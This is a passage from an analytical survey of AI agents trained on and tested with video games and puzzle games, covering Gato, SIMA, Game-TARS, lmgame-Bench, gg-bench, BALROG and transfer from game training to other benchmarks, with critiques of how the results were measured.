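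Meta-World, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019, consists of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The tasks have far more in common than Atari games do, but algorithms that could learn them individually struggled to learn as few as ten together. In 2025, McLean and colleagues released a corrected version, Meta-World+, and reported that numerous undocumented changes to the benchmark had prevented fair comparisons between algorithms.

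In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a separate agent on each of Meta-World's 50 tasks and recorded its behavior as it learned. They then trained a single network with 79 million parameters to imitate the recordings, and it succeeded 96.6 percent of the time on average. One fairly small network could therefore hold all 50 skills, and the hard part had been learning them together by trial and error.

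### Gato

Reed and colleagues took the same approach much further with Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. These included Atari and Procgen games, navigation in 3D mazes, simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and block stacking with a real robot arm. Gato could also caption images and hold a simple conversation.

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it handles all these tasks by predicting tokens in a sequence. Software first converts the data from each task into tokens. It cuts pictures into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, writes button presses as whole numbers and rounds continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, to one of 1,024 values. Gato learns to predict the next token when that token is text or an action. To play a game, it receives a picture and predicts an action. The software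 carries out the action, adds the next picture to the sequence and repeats the process.

The training data for the simulated tasks came from specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that earned at least 80 percent of the specialist's best sustained score. Because Gato received no label identifying the task, they began each test by giving it part of a successful demonstration.

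Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human on 23 games. A version of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so on 44. On the seven games where that version fell short, the specialists that supplied the data also scored below the average human. Interference between tasks may explain Gato's lower count, but Atari also made up only about a fifth of its training data.

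The more important test was whether this training helped with a new task. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks and trained versions of a smaller, 364-million-parameter Gato on different parts of the remaining data. They then trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of one held-out task and compared it with a network trained only on those demonstrations.

| Held-out task | Pretraining on all data | Pretraining on the same family of tasks | Pretraining on text and images only |
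|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | Best result, by a small margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Close to the maximum score | Close to the maximum score | Helpful |
| Boxing (Atari) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

In Boxing, the network without pretraining seemed to do better than all the others. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data. Pretraining on other Atari games did not help either, so the problem cannot simply be that most of the data came from outside Atari. Reed and colleagues cite an earlier study that found transfer between Atari games difficult because their visuals, controls and strategies differ so much.

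Transfer was much stronger between closely related robot tasks. All of Gato's training data for the robot arm showed it stacking a red block on a blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and trained Gato on these and some simulated ones. It then succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. *RoboCat* (2023) applied largely the same training procedure to robots. Its network learned 240 tasks in the main training, then 13 more from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations each.

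Gato needed this extra training because it learned little from examples in its prompt. In early tests on new environments, a demonstration did not significantly improve its performance. Its memory held only 1,024 tokens, which in some games covered a few moments of play. AdA, by contrast, could improve at an unfamiliar task within a session without changing its weights.

### Forty-one Atari games

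Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of transfer between Atari games in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. They chose 46 games on which DQN does much better than random play, trained one network on 41 and held out five. The data was 4.1 billion steps of play recorded while separate DQN agents learned each game, so it included mistakes from early in training as well as skilled play.

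Simple imitation would reproduce those mistakes. A decision transformer avoids this by learning to predict actions from the score that followed them. In the original version, a person specifies a target score when the agent plays, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains. Lee and colleagues had the network choose its own target. At each step it estimates the probability of every possible future return R, then favours high returns by sampling from probabilities proportional to

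P(R) · exp(10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R_low is −20 and R_high is 100. Suppose the network gives a return of 20 a probability of 90 percent and a return of 80 a probability of 10 percent. The formula multiplies the odds of 80 relative to 20 by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to about 94 percent. The network then predicts the action that would go with a return of 80. A return that it considers impossible stays impossible, so the target remains plausible.

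Across the 41 training games, the network's average human-normalised score (again an interquartile mean) was 126, compared with 101 for the play it had learned from. Specialist networks, each trained on a single game, still did better. Compared with another network that had learned all 41 games by trial and error, its results were uneven. It scored 291 to the other network's 33 on Breakout, but 5 to 1,070 on Bank Heist. Lee and colleagues did not use sticky actions in these tests, so the network could have relied partly on memorised sequences.

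The held-out games were Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The researchers trained a separate copy of the pretrained decision transformer on each, using 1 percent of the recorded data for that game, and did the same with several other pretrained networks. All of these did better than a network trained on the same data without pretraining, and the decision transformer did best on every game.

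The size of the decision transformer's advantage is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues did not report a decision transformer trained from scratch. Their network without pretraining used a different method, conservative Q-learning (CQL). But one of the pretrained networks also used CQL, and it too did better than the network without pretraining. Comparing the two CQL networks is fair, and it shows positive transfer between Atari games.

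This seems to contradict Gato's result on Boxing. One possible explanation is that the five held-out games closely resembled some of the 41 training games, which included other maze and shooting games and another bat-and-ball game, Breakout. Fewer games on the console resemble Boxing. The studies also used different data and methods, so comparing them cannot show whether similarity was the reason.

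### Would scale be enough?

Reed and colleagues compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones did better on the training tasks after the same amount of data. They concluded that by scaling up and refining this approach, "we can build a useful general-purpose agent". Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, went further in May 2022, arguing publicly that progress was now mainly a matter of scale. Lee and colleagues supplied some evidence for this view, finding that their larger decision transformers also did better on held-out games, though only after further training on each one.

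Critics could reply that Gato's breadth came from imitating many specialists. Before Gato could learn a simulated task, someone had to build a scored environment and train an agent to do the task well. Adding another hundred tasks this way would let Gato do more things, but it would not necessarily make Gato better at tasks it had not trained on, and its failure on Boxing is a reason not to assume so.

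Networks trained by imitation could outperform the players they imitated. Lee and colleagues' network did better overall than the play it had learned from, and on some games its best attempts beat the best recorded score. With 100 to 1,000 extra demonstrations, Gato also stacked blocks better than the agent that had supplied them. These were familiar tasks, however, and there was much less evidence that the networks could learn unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues said it was unclear whether Atari data was large and varied enough to show the benefits of scale seen in language and vision.

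The dependence on specialists limited how much a system like Gato could surprise its developers, because they knew which skills they had put into it. But Reed and colleagues warned that successful transfer could make behaviour learned in one context, such as fighting in an arcade game, appear in the wrong one.

### Agents in commercial 3D games

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) used demonstrations from people instead of from the specialists. Google DeepMind recorded human players in commercial games such as No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3, as well as in several research environments, and trained an agent called SIMA to imitate them. SIMA sees the screen, receives an instruction in English such as "go to the spaceship", and controls the keyboard and mouse. Most of its tasks take no more than about ten seconds.

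SIMA, which was trained on several games, did on average 67 percent better than agents trained on a single environment, and it was ahead in all seven environments where the researchers measured performance. Training on several games helped more here than it had with Atari, probably because most 3D games have similar ways of moving, looking around and picking things up.

The researchers also trained versions of SIMA with one environment left out, then tested each version in the environment it had missed, without further training. On Goat Simulator 3, the version that had never played the game did about as well as the specialist. The specialist was better at actions peculiar to the game, while the other version was better at skills that many games share. The test was less strict in most other environments because some of SIMA's image-processing components had already trained on images from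 the held-out game.

On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a game SIMA had trained on, SIMA still succeeded only 34 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for experienced human players. A version of SIMA that received no instructions succeeded 11 percent of the time, so some tasks could be completed just by doing something plausible.

SIMA 2 uses Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also accepts images. Google DeepMind trained it on human play mixed with ordinary language-model data, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. In two games kept out of this training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA, its success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the original SIMA's in each. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 types of task, while the original did so in only two.

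To see how hard Minecraft and ASKA are for beginners, the researchers recruited people who had played other video games but neither of these. On their first attempts, these players succeeded on 19 percent of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of the sampled ASKA tasks. *SIMA 2* presents the agent's initial performance as approaching a newcomer's. But people improved so quickly that the researchers no longer considered them beginners after two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out this fast improvement, which is most of what makes people general learners.

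SIMA 2 could also improve at ASKA, but through further training on attempts that Gemini had scored, as in Genie 3's worlds. It initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks and eventually passed them all. Its average score rose above that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. The same Gemini-based scorer produced both the training signal and these results, so part of the gain could come from learning what the scorer rewards. A separate test suggests that some of the improvement was real. With a person giving instructions, an agent that had practised on tasks Gemini chose built a shelter within an hour and got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2.

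### What game training adds to a language model

When a system like SIMA 2 plays a new game, it can draw on both its training in other games and the knowledge of its underlying model, Gemini. SIMA 2 had not been trained to play Minecraft, but Gemini's training data presumably included a great deal about it. ASKA is a better test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game because it became available only in June 2024, and much less had been written about it.

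Gemini's knowledge was not enough for it to play well. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0 percent. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in the same environments. Game training taught it to turn what it saw into suitable key presses and mouse movements. The Gemini models may have scored low partly because they had to respond in an unfamiliar way, although the researchers put considerable effort into the prompts.

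This comparison covers only environments that SIMA 2 had trained on. To measure what game training contributes in a new game, the researchers would also have to report how Gemini performs on ASKA and Minecraft without that training. Comparing SIMA 2 with the original SIMA does not isolate this contribution, because the two differ in their training data, methods and underlying models. SIMA 2's ability to interpret emoji, or instructions in French when all its gameplay instructions were in English, is easier to attribute to Gemini than to game training.

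Game training also made the model worse at other work. The table shows how its scores changed relative to the Gemini model it started from.

| Test | After imitating play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* describes these losses as minor, but a fall of nearly a fifth in science is substantial, especially since the training mixture included ordinary language-model data to prevent it. This is negative transfer, in which training on games made the model worse at reasoning, whereas a risk assessor would worry about game training that made it better. Other kinds of game training may not have this effect. SIMA 2 learned fast control of a keyboard and mouse, whereas other researchers have trained language models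 on small text and puzzle games that require written reasoning.

### Training on hundreds of games

The Chinese company ByteDance trained *Game-TARS* (2025) on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games, image and text data, and recordings of agents doing office and programming work. Like SIMA, the agent uses a keyboard and mouse, so its developers could combine recordings from very different games.

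The developers also measured how other data affected performance in Minecraft. Adding data from other games raised the agent's success rate from 42 to 65 percent, and adding the image data and the recordings of non-game work raised it to 72 percent. This is evidence of positive transfer into a game, including from work outside games. However, each addition also made the training set larger, and the developers did not report how much the same amount of extra Minecraft data would have improved performance.

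After training on many games, the agent sometimes pressed the space bar to jump, as most games require, even when its instructions specified another key. The developers countered this by randomly reassigning keys during training. They also found that the player repeated the previous action in over 90 percent of recorded steps, so a network could predict actions well by copying the last one. When they gave less weight to repeated actions, overall accuracy fell from 59 to 47 percent, but accuracy on steps where the action changed rose from 12 to 39 percent, and the agent played better.

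*Game-TARS* also reports tests on unseen games. On two of four browser games, the agent beat the best score from a small group of first-time players. The games were paused while the agent computed its next move, so it did not face the time pressure that human players do. On maps from the shooting game Doom, it generally beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the leading general models of the time. Those models had not received the same training in keyboard-and-mouse play, and the agent had already practised on other shooting games.

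Lumine, another ByteDance agent from 2025, suggests that the number of training games may matter less than their similarity to the new one. It was built on a model that handles images and language, and the only game it trained on was the role-playing game Genshin Impact. With no further training, it completed missions of about 100 minutes in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, both far longer than SIMA's ten-second tasks. But both games have menus and quests similar to Genshin Impact's, and it is unclear how much of Lumine's success came from its game training and how much from abilities its underlying model already had.

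*NitroGen* (2026) learned from still more games. Its developers used software to extract players' actions from 40,000 hours of public videos covering more than 1,000 games, so they did not have to train specialists or hire players. The agent learned to predict actions directly from pictures, without a language model to reason about the game. On games kept out of training, its largest improvement in success rate over models trained from scratch was 52 percent in relative terms; a rise from 25 to 38 percent, for example, would be an improvement of that size. Gato's pretraining had failed to help with Boxing in the same kind of comparison.

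## Language models on suites of games

Game-TARS and NitroGen learned from recordings of play. Researchers also test ordinary language models, which have had no special training for games. Their weights stay fixed during the test, and they get no practice at the game beforehand, so in one sense every game is held out. But their training data probably includes strategy guides and walkthroughs for any well-known game. Outsiders cannot check, because companies rarely disclose that data. A good score could mean that a model worked out how to play or that it recalled what people had written.

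A language model also needs a harness to play. The harness turns the game state into a prompt and the model's reply into a button press. It usually keeps notes too, because a long game produces more text than the model can take in at once. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

### Switching the harness on and off

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness made of modules that testers can switch on or off. The paper tests 13 models on six games: Super Mario Bros., Tetris, Candy Crush, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the number puzzle 2048, and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama in which the player exposes contradictions in testimony.

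In the four grid-based games, the perception module replaces the picture with a table of objects and their positions, which it reads from the game's data. The memory module keeps a record of recent moves and adds written lessons about what went wrong. Testers can also choose whether a model writes out long reasoning before it moves. The table gives some scores from the first version of *lmgame-Bench* (2025), with and without the perception and memory modules.

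| Player | Sokoban | Tetris | Candy Crush | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 → 8 | 31 → 42 | 106 → 647 | 8 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 → 4.3 | 12 → 23 | 177 → 416 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 13 → 16 | 126 → 484 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 147 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 10 | 117 | 0 |

Without the harness, o3 did slightly worse than random play at Candy Crush and worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it o3 did much better than both. Across all the games, 40 percent of runs without the harness failed to beat random play, compared with about 13 percent of runs with it.

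Switching on one module at a time helps locate a model's weakness. A smaller model, o4-mini, scored 1.3 at Sokoban with no modules, 1.3 with memory alone and 5.3 with perception alone, so it could plan some moves but had trouble reading the board. GPT-4o scored zero even with both modules, so its problem went beyond reading the board.

The harness used o3 to write the memory module's lessons and to describe the screen in Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney. This made the comparison unequal, because the other models' scores partly reflect o3's abilities, while o3 worked from its own notes. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. In 2048, o4-mini averaged 4,432 points with one carefully written prompt and 3,680 with another. Automatic prompt optimisation narrowed such differences by 34 to 63 percent in the three models tested.

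In December 2025, o3 was still first on LMGame Bench's *Leaderboard*, with an average normalised score of 88 to GPT-5's 75. GPT-5 was better at Sokoban and Tetris but far behind at Super Mario Bros. Results in that game vary widely, and o3's score came from a single run.

In *Orak*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 commercial games. Adding steps for reflection and planning raised GPT-4o's score in the farming game Stardew Valley from 35 to 81 out of 100. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored zero there with or without those steps. More steps did not always help. In Ace Attorney, reflection alone raised GPT-4o's score from 50 to 85, but reflection and planning together raised it only to 53. Replacing the text description of Stardew Valley with a screenshot lowered GPT-4o's score from 81 to zero.

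Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average rank of the 15 models in Orak, with GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o tied just behind it. That tie is hard to interpret, because Park and colleagues chose the harness for each game based on what worked best for GPT-4o. GPT-5 outscored three human novices at Stardew Valley by 92 to 70 but lost to them at Super Mario by 32 to 100.

### What the games have in common with other tests

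To find out which other abilities the games measure, Hu, Huo and colleagues also compared models' results on the games with their results on 20 established tests. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Sokoban correlated strongly with tests of mathematics and coding, and Ace Attorney with a test of language. Candy Crush correlated with coding, while Tetris and 2048 correlated with pattern-finding puzzles. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores were too erratic.

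Only eight of the 13 models were in this comparison. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With all 13, it would have to reach about 0.56. Comparing five games with 20 tests also produces 100 correlations, and about five of them would be significant by chance if the games and tests were unrelated.

A bigger difficulty is that some of the eight models were stronger than others at most things. If o3 is near the top on both Sokoban and mathematics, and GPT-4o is near the bottom on both, scores on the two tests will correlate even if Sokoban requires no mathematics. To show that Sokoban has a special connection with mathematics, researchers would need many models of similar overall strength but different specialities.

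The paper's attempt to break each game down into abilities illustrates the problem. The paper predicts the models' ranking on a game from their weighted rankings in five categories of test. It fits six numbers (the five weights and a constant) to only eight models, so a close fit is not surprising. In one version, Tetris depends mostly on coding, mathematics and language. When the researchers kept the same games but replaced the language and physics categories with general knowledge and puzzles, nearly all the weight moved to puzzles, and the weight on mathematics fell from 1.98 to 0.005.

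The appendix also appears to have mislabelled columns, since it ranks GPT-4o first of the eight models on the AIME mathematics competition and o3 seventh. This makes the correlations hard for others to check. The study does support the conclusion that models which did well on standard tests in 2025 also tended to do well at several of these games, but it cannot show which abilities a particular game measures.

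### Remembering the script

Contamination means that the training data contained the answers to the test. For example, a model that already knows which piece of evidence wins a particular trial in Ace Attorney doesn't need to solve the case. By contrast, knowing that a block marked with a question mark may contain a mushroom is ordinary background knowledge, which many human players have too.

To test for memorization, *lmgame-Bench* asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases of Ace Attorney, then measured how closely their text resembled the real script. Models that came closer to the script also scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. Memorization may have raised their scores, although stronger models might be better at both recalling text and solving legal puzzles.

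The researchers then replaced the names of people and objects with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrased the clues and required the models to justify each action. Among the six models they retested, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62, although they report that it disappeared. With so few models, 0.62 is compatible with no correlation, but also with one as strong as before. The changes may well have reduced the models' reliance on memory, but the test was too small to show that they eliminated it.

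Contamination is not inevitable, even for popular puzzles. The software company Quesma (2026) reran its test on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around, and found no sign that the models already knew the solutions.

Some researchers use games that models already know, and change names and check for leaks to compensate. Others have tried to avoid the problem by inventing games, rebuilding existing ones or generating new worlds within a known game.

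### Games invented by a language model

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a benchmark built from 1,000 two-player games. OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules of the games and then programmed them, at a total cost of $1,162. If the games leak into training data, the same procedure can produce new ones.

The benchmark also needed opponents for games that nobody had played. For each game, Verma and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning against itself for a million steps and saved four versions along the way. They looked for a version that beat another more than 80 percent of the time, and made the loser the language models' opponent. This guaranteed that a better strategy than the opponent's existed. After they also discarded games that crashed, never ended or took too much computing, 126 remained.

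In 2025, ordinary language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7 to 10 percent of their games, while the reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31 to 36 percent. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they suggest that reasoning step by step helped a great deal in unfamiliar games. However, o1 played best and also wrote the games, and games that suited its reasoning may have been easier for it to write.

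A new game can also be a version of an old problem. In Isolation, one of the 126 games, players take turns claiming a square on a line of 13, and no claimed square may be next to another. Whoever leaves the opponent without a move wins. The first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring the opponent's moves. This trick appears in many books of mathematical puzzles, so a model could know it without having seen Isolation.

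The filters also reduced the variety of the games. Combat games fell from 31 percent of the original thousand to 9 percent of the final set, while number games rose from 20 to 37 percent, probably because they are easier to program correctly. High scores on gg-bench would therefore be better evidence that a model can reason about short, fully described games than that it can learn an unfamiliar world.

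### Popular games, rebuilt

For AI GameStore, Ying and colleagues collected existing games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. One language model selected suitable games, and another wrote a new version of each in JavaScript. People then played the new versions and asked for corrections, 4.7 times per game on average. The researchers keep 90 of the 100 games private.

A model cannot succeed at these versions by replaying a memorised sequence of moves from the original, but its general knowledge of the original still applies. Participants who compared clips rated the mechanics of the new versions as very similar to those of the originals, at 86 out of 100. The model's prior knowledge is less of a problem here than it would be in gg-bench, because the human players also have experience of similar games.

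Each of the 106 human players had two minutes per game. The models also had two minutes of game time, but the harness paused the game every second while they chose their next move, and overall they took 12 to 18 times as long as people. The models had most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game world behaves. They did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games as on games that need fast reactions, so slow reactions do not seem to explain their low scores.

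The best model's overall score of 8.5 percent of the human median depends partly on how Ying and colleagues combined the results. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root, and they counted any score below 1 as 1. A model that scored 1 on a third of the games and 25 on the rest would get

1^(1/3) × 25^(2/3) ≈ 8.5

although its ordinary average would be 17. If the minimum were 0.1 instead, and the model had scored zero on the games it failed, its result would drop to about 4. A large gap between models and people would remain under any of these choices, but "8.5 percent of human level" is not a precise measurement of it.

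Two minutes is also very little time for learning. Ying and colleagues propose to test how well machines learn new games, but this first experiment, with models from 2025, mostly measured how well the models played at the start.

### NetHack and the other BALROG games

*BALROG* (Paglieri et al., 2025) uses existing research environments and relies mainly on variation within them. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the six environments are simple navigation in BabyAI, text adventures in TextWorld, a version of Baba Is You, the survival game Crafter, the dungeon puzzles of MiniHack, and the full game of NetHack. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every run, a run can take tens of thousands of actions, and death is permanent.

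According to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests scoring low across the board*, GPT-4o led the first round of tests with 32 percent overall, scoring 78 percent on BabyAI and 33 percent on Crafter. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces later leaderboard results in which Gemini 3 Pro scored 57 percent on Crafter and 40 percent on MiniHack, but only 6.8 percent on NetHack.

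*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the NetHack percentage is based on the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level a model reaches. It gives the probability that a human player who got that far would go on to win, rather than the share of the game the model has completed. A model that rushed downstairs in poor condition might therefore get a score that overstates its own chance of winning.

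Better harnesses have produced much higher scores. Fox and colleagues gave coding agents a log of everything that had happened, which they could search by writing code. The best single run reached 25.7 percent. When an agent played five games in a row and kept its log, its best game reached 40.8 percent. Both figures are the best of several attempts, whereas the leaderboard reports averages. The five games also used the same random seed, so an agent could benefit from remembering the dungeon as well as from learning to play better.

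A model cannot memorise the map of a new NetHack dungeon, but it can still use the large amount of general advice that players have written. The low leaderboard scores show that such knowledge can do little to help a model that has to apply it over thousands of moves. Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game. A detailed strategy guide helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, leaving them well below an expert player's 20. Contamination can inflate scores on a game with a fixed solution, such as Ace Attorney, but it helps much less in a long game that unfolds differently each time.

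### Are the games people enjoy a fair sample?

Even an uncontaminated test of many games shows general ability only if the games are a good sample of what an intelligent system should be able to do. Ying and colleagues argue that human games are a good sample because people use play to prepare for life.

Using human games avoids a problem with Legg and Hutter's proposal to weight environments by simplicity, which would fill the test with programs that mean nothing to anyone. It also means that no single group of researchers chooses the tasks.

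Games are an unusual set of tasks because people choose them for fun. A good game has a clear goal, gives frequent feedback and can be won with a reasonable amount of effort. Much real work has none of these features. An engineer looking for a fault in a large program may spend days without knowing whether a solution exists, and with no score to show progress.

Defenders can answer that the proposal concerns *human-like* intelligence, so human preferences are a reasonable guide to what belongs in the test. They can also point out that people enjoy a very wide range of things, including games that take hundreds of hours and games that simulate tedious jobs. This is a fair defence of the unlimited set of games that Ying and colleagues imagine, but it does much less for the 100 that they tested. Their selection favoured games that are playable within a few minutes, have a numerical score and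 need little specialist knowledge. They also required enough spare lives for players to learn from failure. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the result covers only a small region of human games, mostly casual ones. (The players found them only moderately fun, at 52 out of 100.)

For risk assessment, the bias matters most when a model scores badly, because a low score on casual video games is poor evidence that the model is safe. The abilities that make a system dangerous may involve long, dull work in text and code, which such games hardly test. A model could fail most of the games in AI GameStore because it cannot follow moving objects on a screen, and still be very good at finding software flaws.

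## Training language models on games and testing them elsewhere

To test whether getting better at games makes a language model better at anything else, researchers train it on games, then compare it with the original model on tests that contain none of those games. A correlation between game scores and other test scores cannot show this effect. SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics and science after its game training, but most groups that used small games requiring written reasoning report gains.

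### Rewards that a program can check

These experiments mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which a program checks. Games suit this method because a program can apply the rules and generate as many positions as the researchers want.

The model usually answers each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the results. Suppose a model considers the same position in Snake four times and gets it right twice. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. One common algorithm subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, so a right answer ends up with 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a wrong one with 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every difference is zero and the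 model learns nothing from that position.

The algorithm reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning that led to the move. Training on games might therefore strengthen habits that are useful elsewhere, such as working through options one by one.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers often present the results as a transfer matrix, with a row for each kind of training and a column for each test. *lmgame-Bench* contains a small one, made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on a simplified version of either Sokoban or Tetris.

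| Trained on | Sokoban | Tetris | Blocksworld (2D) | WebShop | GSM8K | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 11.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 89.5 | 25.0 |
| Sokoban | 24.2 | 17.6 | 29.5 | 19.1 | 89.0 | 17.5 |
| Tetris | 13.3 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 89.0 | 19.8 |

Subtracting the top row from the other rows gives the effect of training. Training on Sokoban raised the Sokoban score by 12.9 points, which shows only that the model improved at the game it practised. It also raised the Tetris score by 8.6 points, which is transfer. The gain was even larger on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and training also helped on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

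If a test score rises whatever the model trained on, the model may have learned something basic, such as how to give its answer in the required form, rather than a skill specific to one game. For example, both kinds of training raised the WebShop score.

The researchers concluded that neither game helped with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or BIRD, a test of writing database queries. The GSM8K result is weak evidence, because the model already solved 89.5 percent of the problems. The model had plenty of room to improve on BIRD, but its score fell by 7.5 points after training on Sokoban and 5.2 after Tetris, which looks like negative transfer.

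After Sokoban training, Blocksworld scores improved on the two-dimensional version shown in the table and on a one-dimensional version, but the score on a text version went from 64.7 to 64.1. The training may have improved the model's reading of layouts more than its planning.

### Transfer between games

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) took a model that accepts images, trained it on one of four games at a time, and tested it on all four. In one of the games, FrozenLake, the player has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Scores can be negative.

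| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on FrozenLake made the model worse at 2048. Meng and colleagues suggest that it had learned cautious, local moves, which do not work in a game where every move shifts the whole board. This was the only drop among the 12 results from training on one game and testing on another. Most of the others were gains of less than 10 points, but training on any of the other games raised the model's FrozenLake score by at least 25 points. Before this training, the model scored almost nothing on FrozenLake, so it may have lacked something that any of these games would teach.

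Meng and colleagues also tested six categories of one-step visual puzzle, and some of the results are odd if training teaches specific skills. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the score on unseen algorithmic puzzles by only 0.9 points, but it raised the score on "cognition" puzzles, such as mentally rotating objects, by 15.5 points. Training on cognition puzzles raised that score by 16.7 points. Training on geometry puzzles lowered the score on combinatorial puzzles by 3.4 points, while scores in the other four categories rose or barely changed.

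Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, found similarly selective transfer with text puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a category of games. Its score rose from 23.8 to 45.6 on algebra and from 11.6 to 24.7 on cognition, but by only 2.7 points on graph problems. On ARC-style puzzles, its score fell from 6.5 to 4.3. After training, the model still solved only 3.3 percent of problems from a held-out game task, up from none before. Since it barely learned to play but nearly doubled its algebra score, the algebra gain probably did not come from learning strategies for winning games.

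Training agents on tasks that take many steps can help them much less outside the training environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one of five environments at a time: WebShop, a search task, household chores, a simple grid world and a game about crafting items in Minecraft. On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained on and about 3 points in each of the others.

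That small average combines large gains and losses. Training on the crafting game raised the score on household chores from 26.6 to 31.5 and on WebShop from 28.6 to 38.3. Training on the grid world cut the WebShop score to 10.3, although grid games had helped with WebShop in *lmgame-Bench*. Both studies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its WebShop score before training was 28.6 in this study and 7.0 in *lmgame-Bench*. Differences in prompts and scoring could therefore matter as much as the choice of game. Xi and colleagues got better overall results by training on several environments, either together or one after another.

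### From Snake to geometry

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on games transfers to school and university subjects. They used a method they call ViGaL (Visual Game Learning) to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two small games. In a two-player version of Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

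| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Scenes with blocks | University subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 45.9 |
| Both games | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |
| Snake with random labels | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 | not reported |

All of these tests combine questions with pictures. The model gained about 3 points in mathematics and about 27 on arithmetic about scenes with blocks. Its general visual ability hardly changed, whereas SIMA 2's gains came with losses in other abilities.

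The last row is a control in which the program rewarded the model for agreeing with randomly chosen moves. Nearly all the benefit disappeared, so the model needed correct feedback about Snake, not just extra training.

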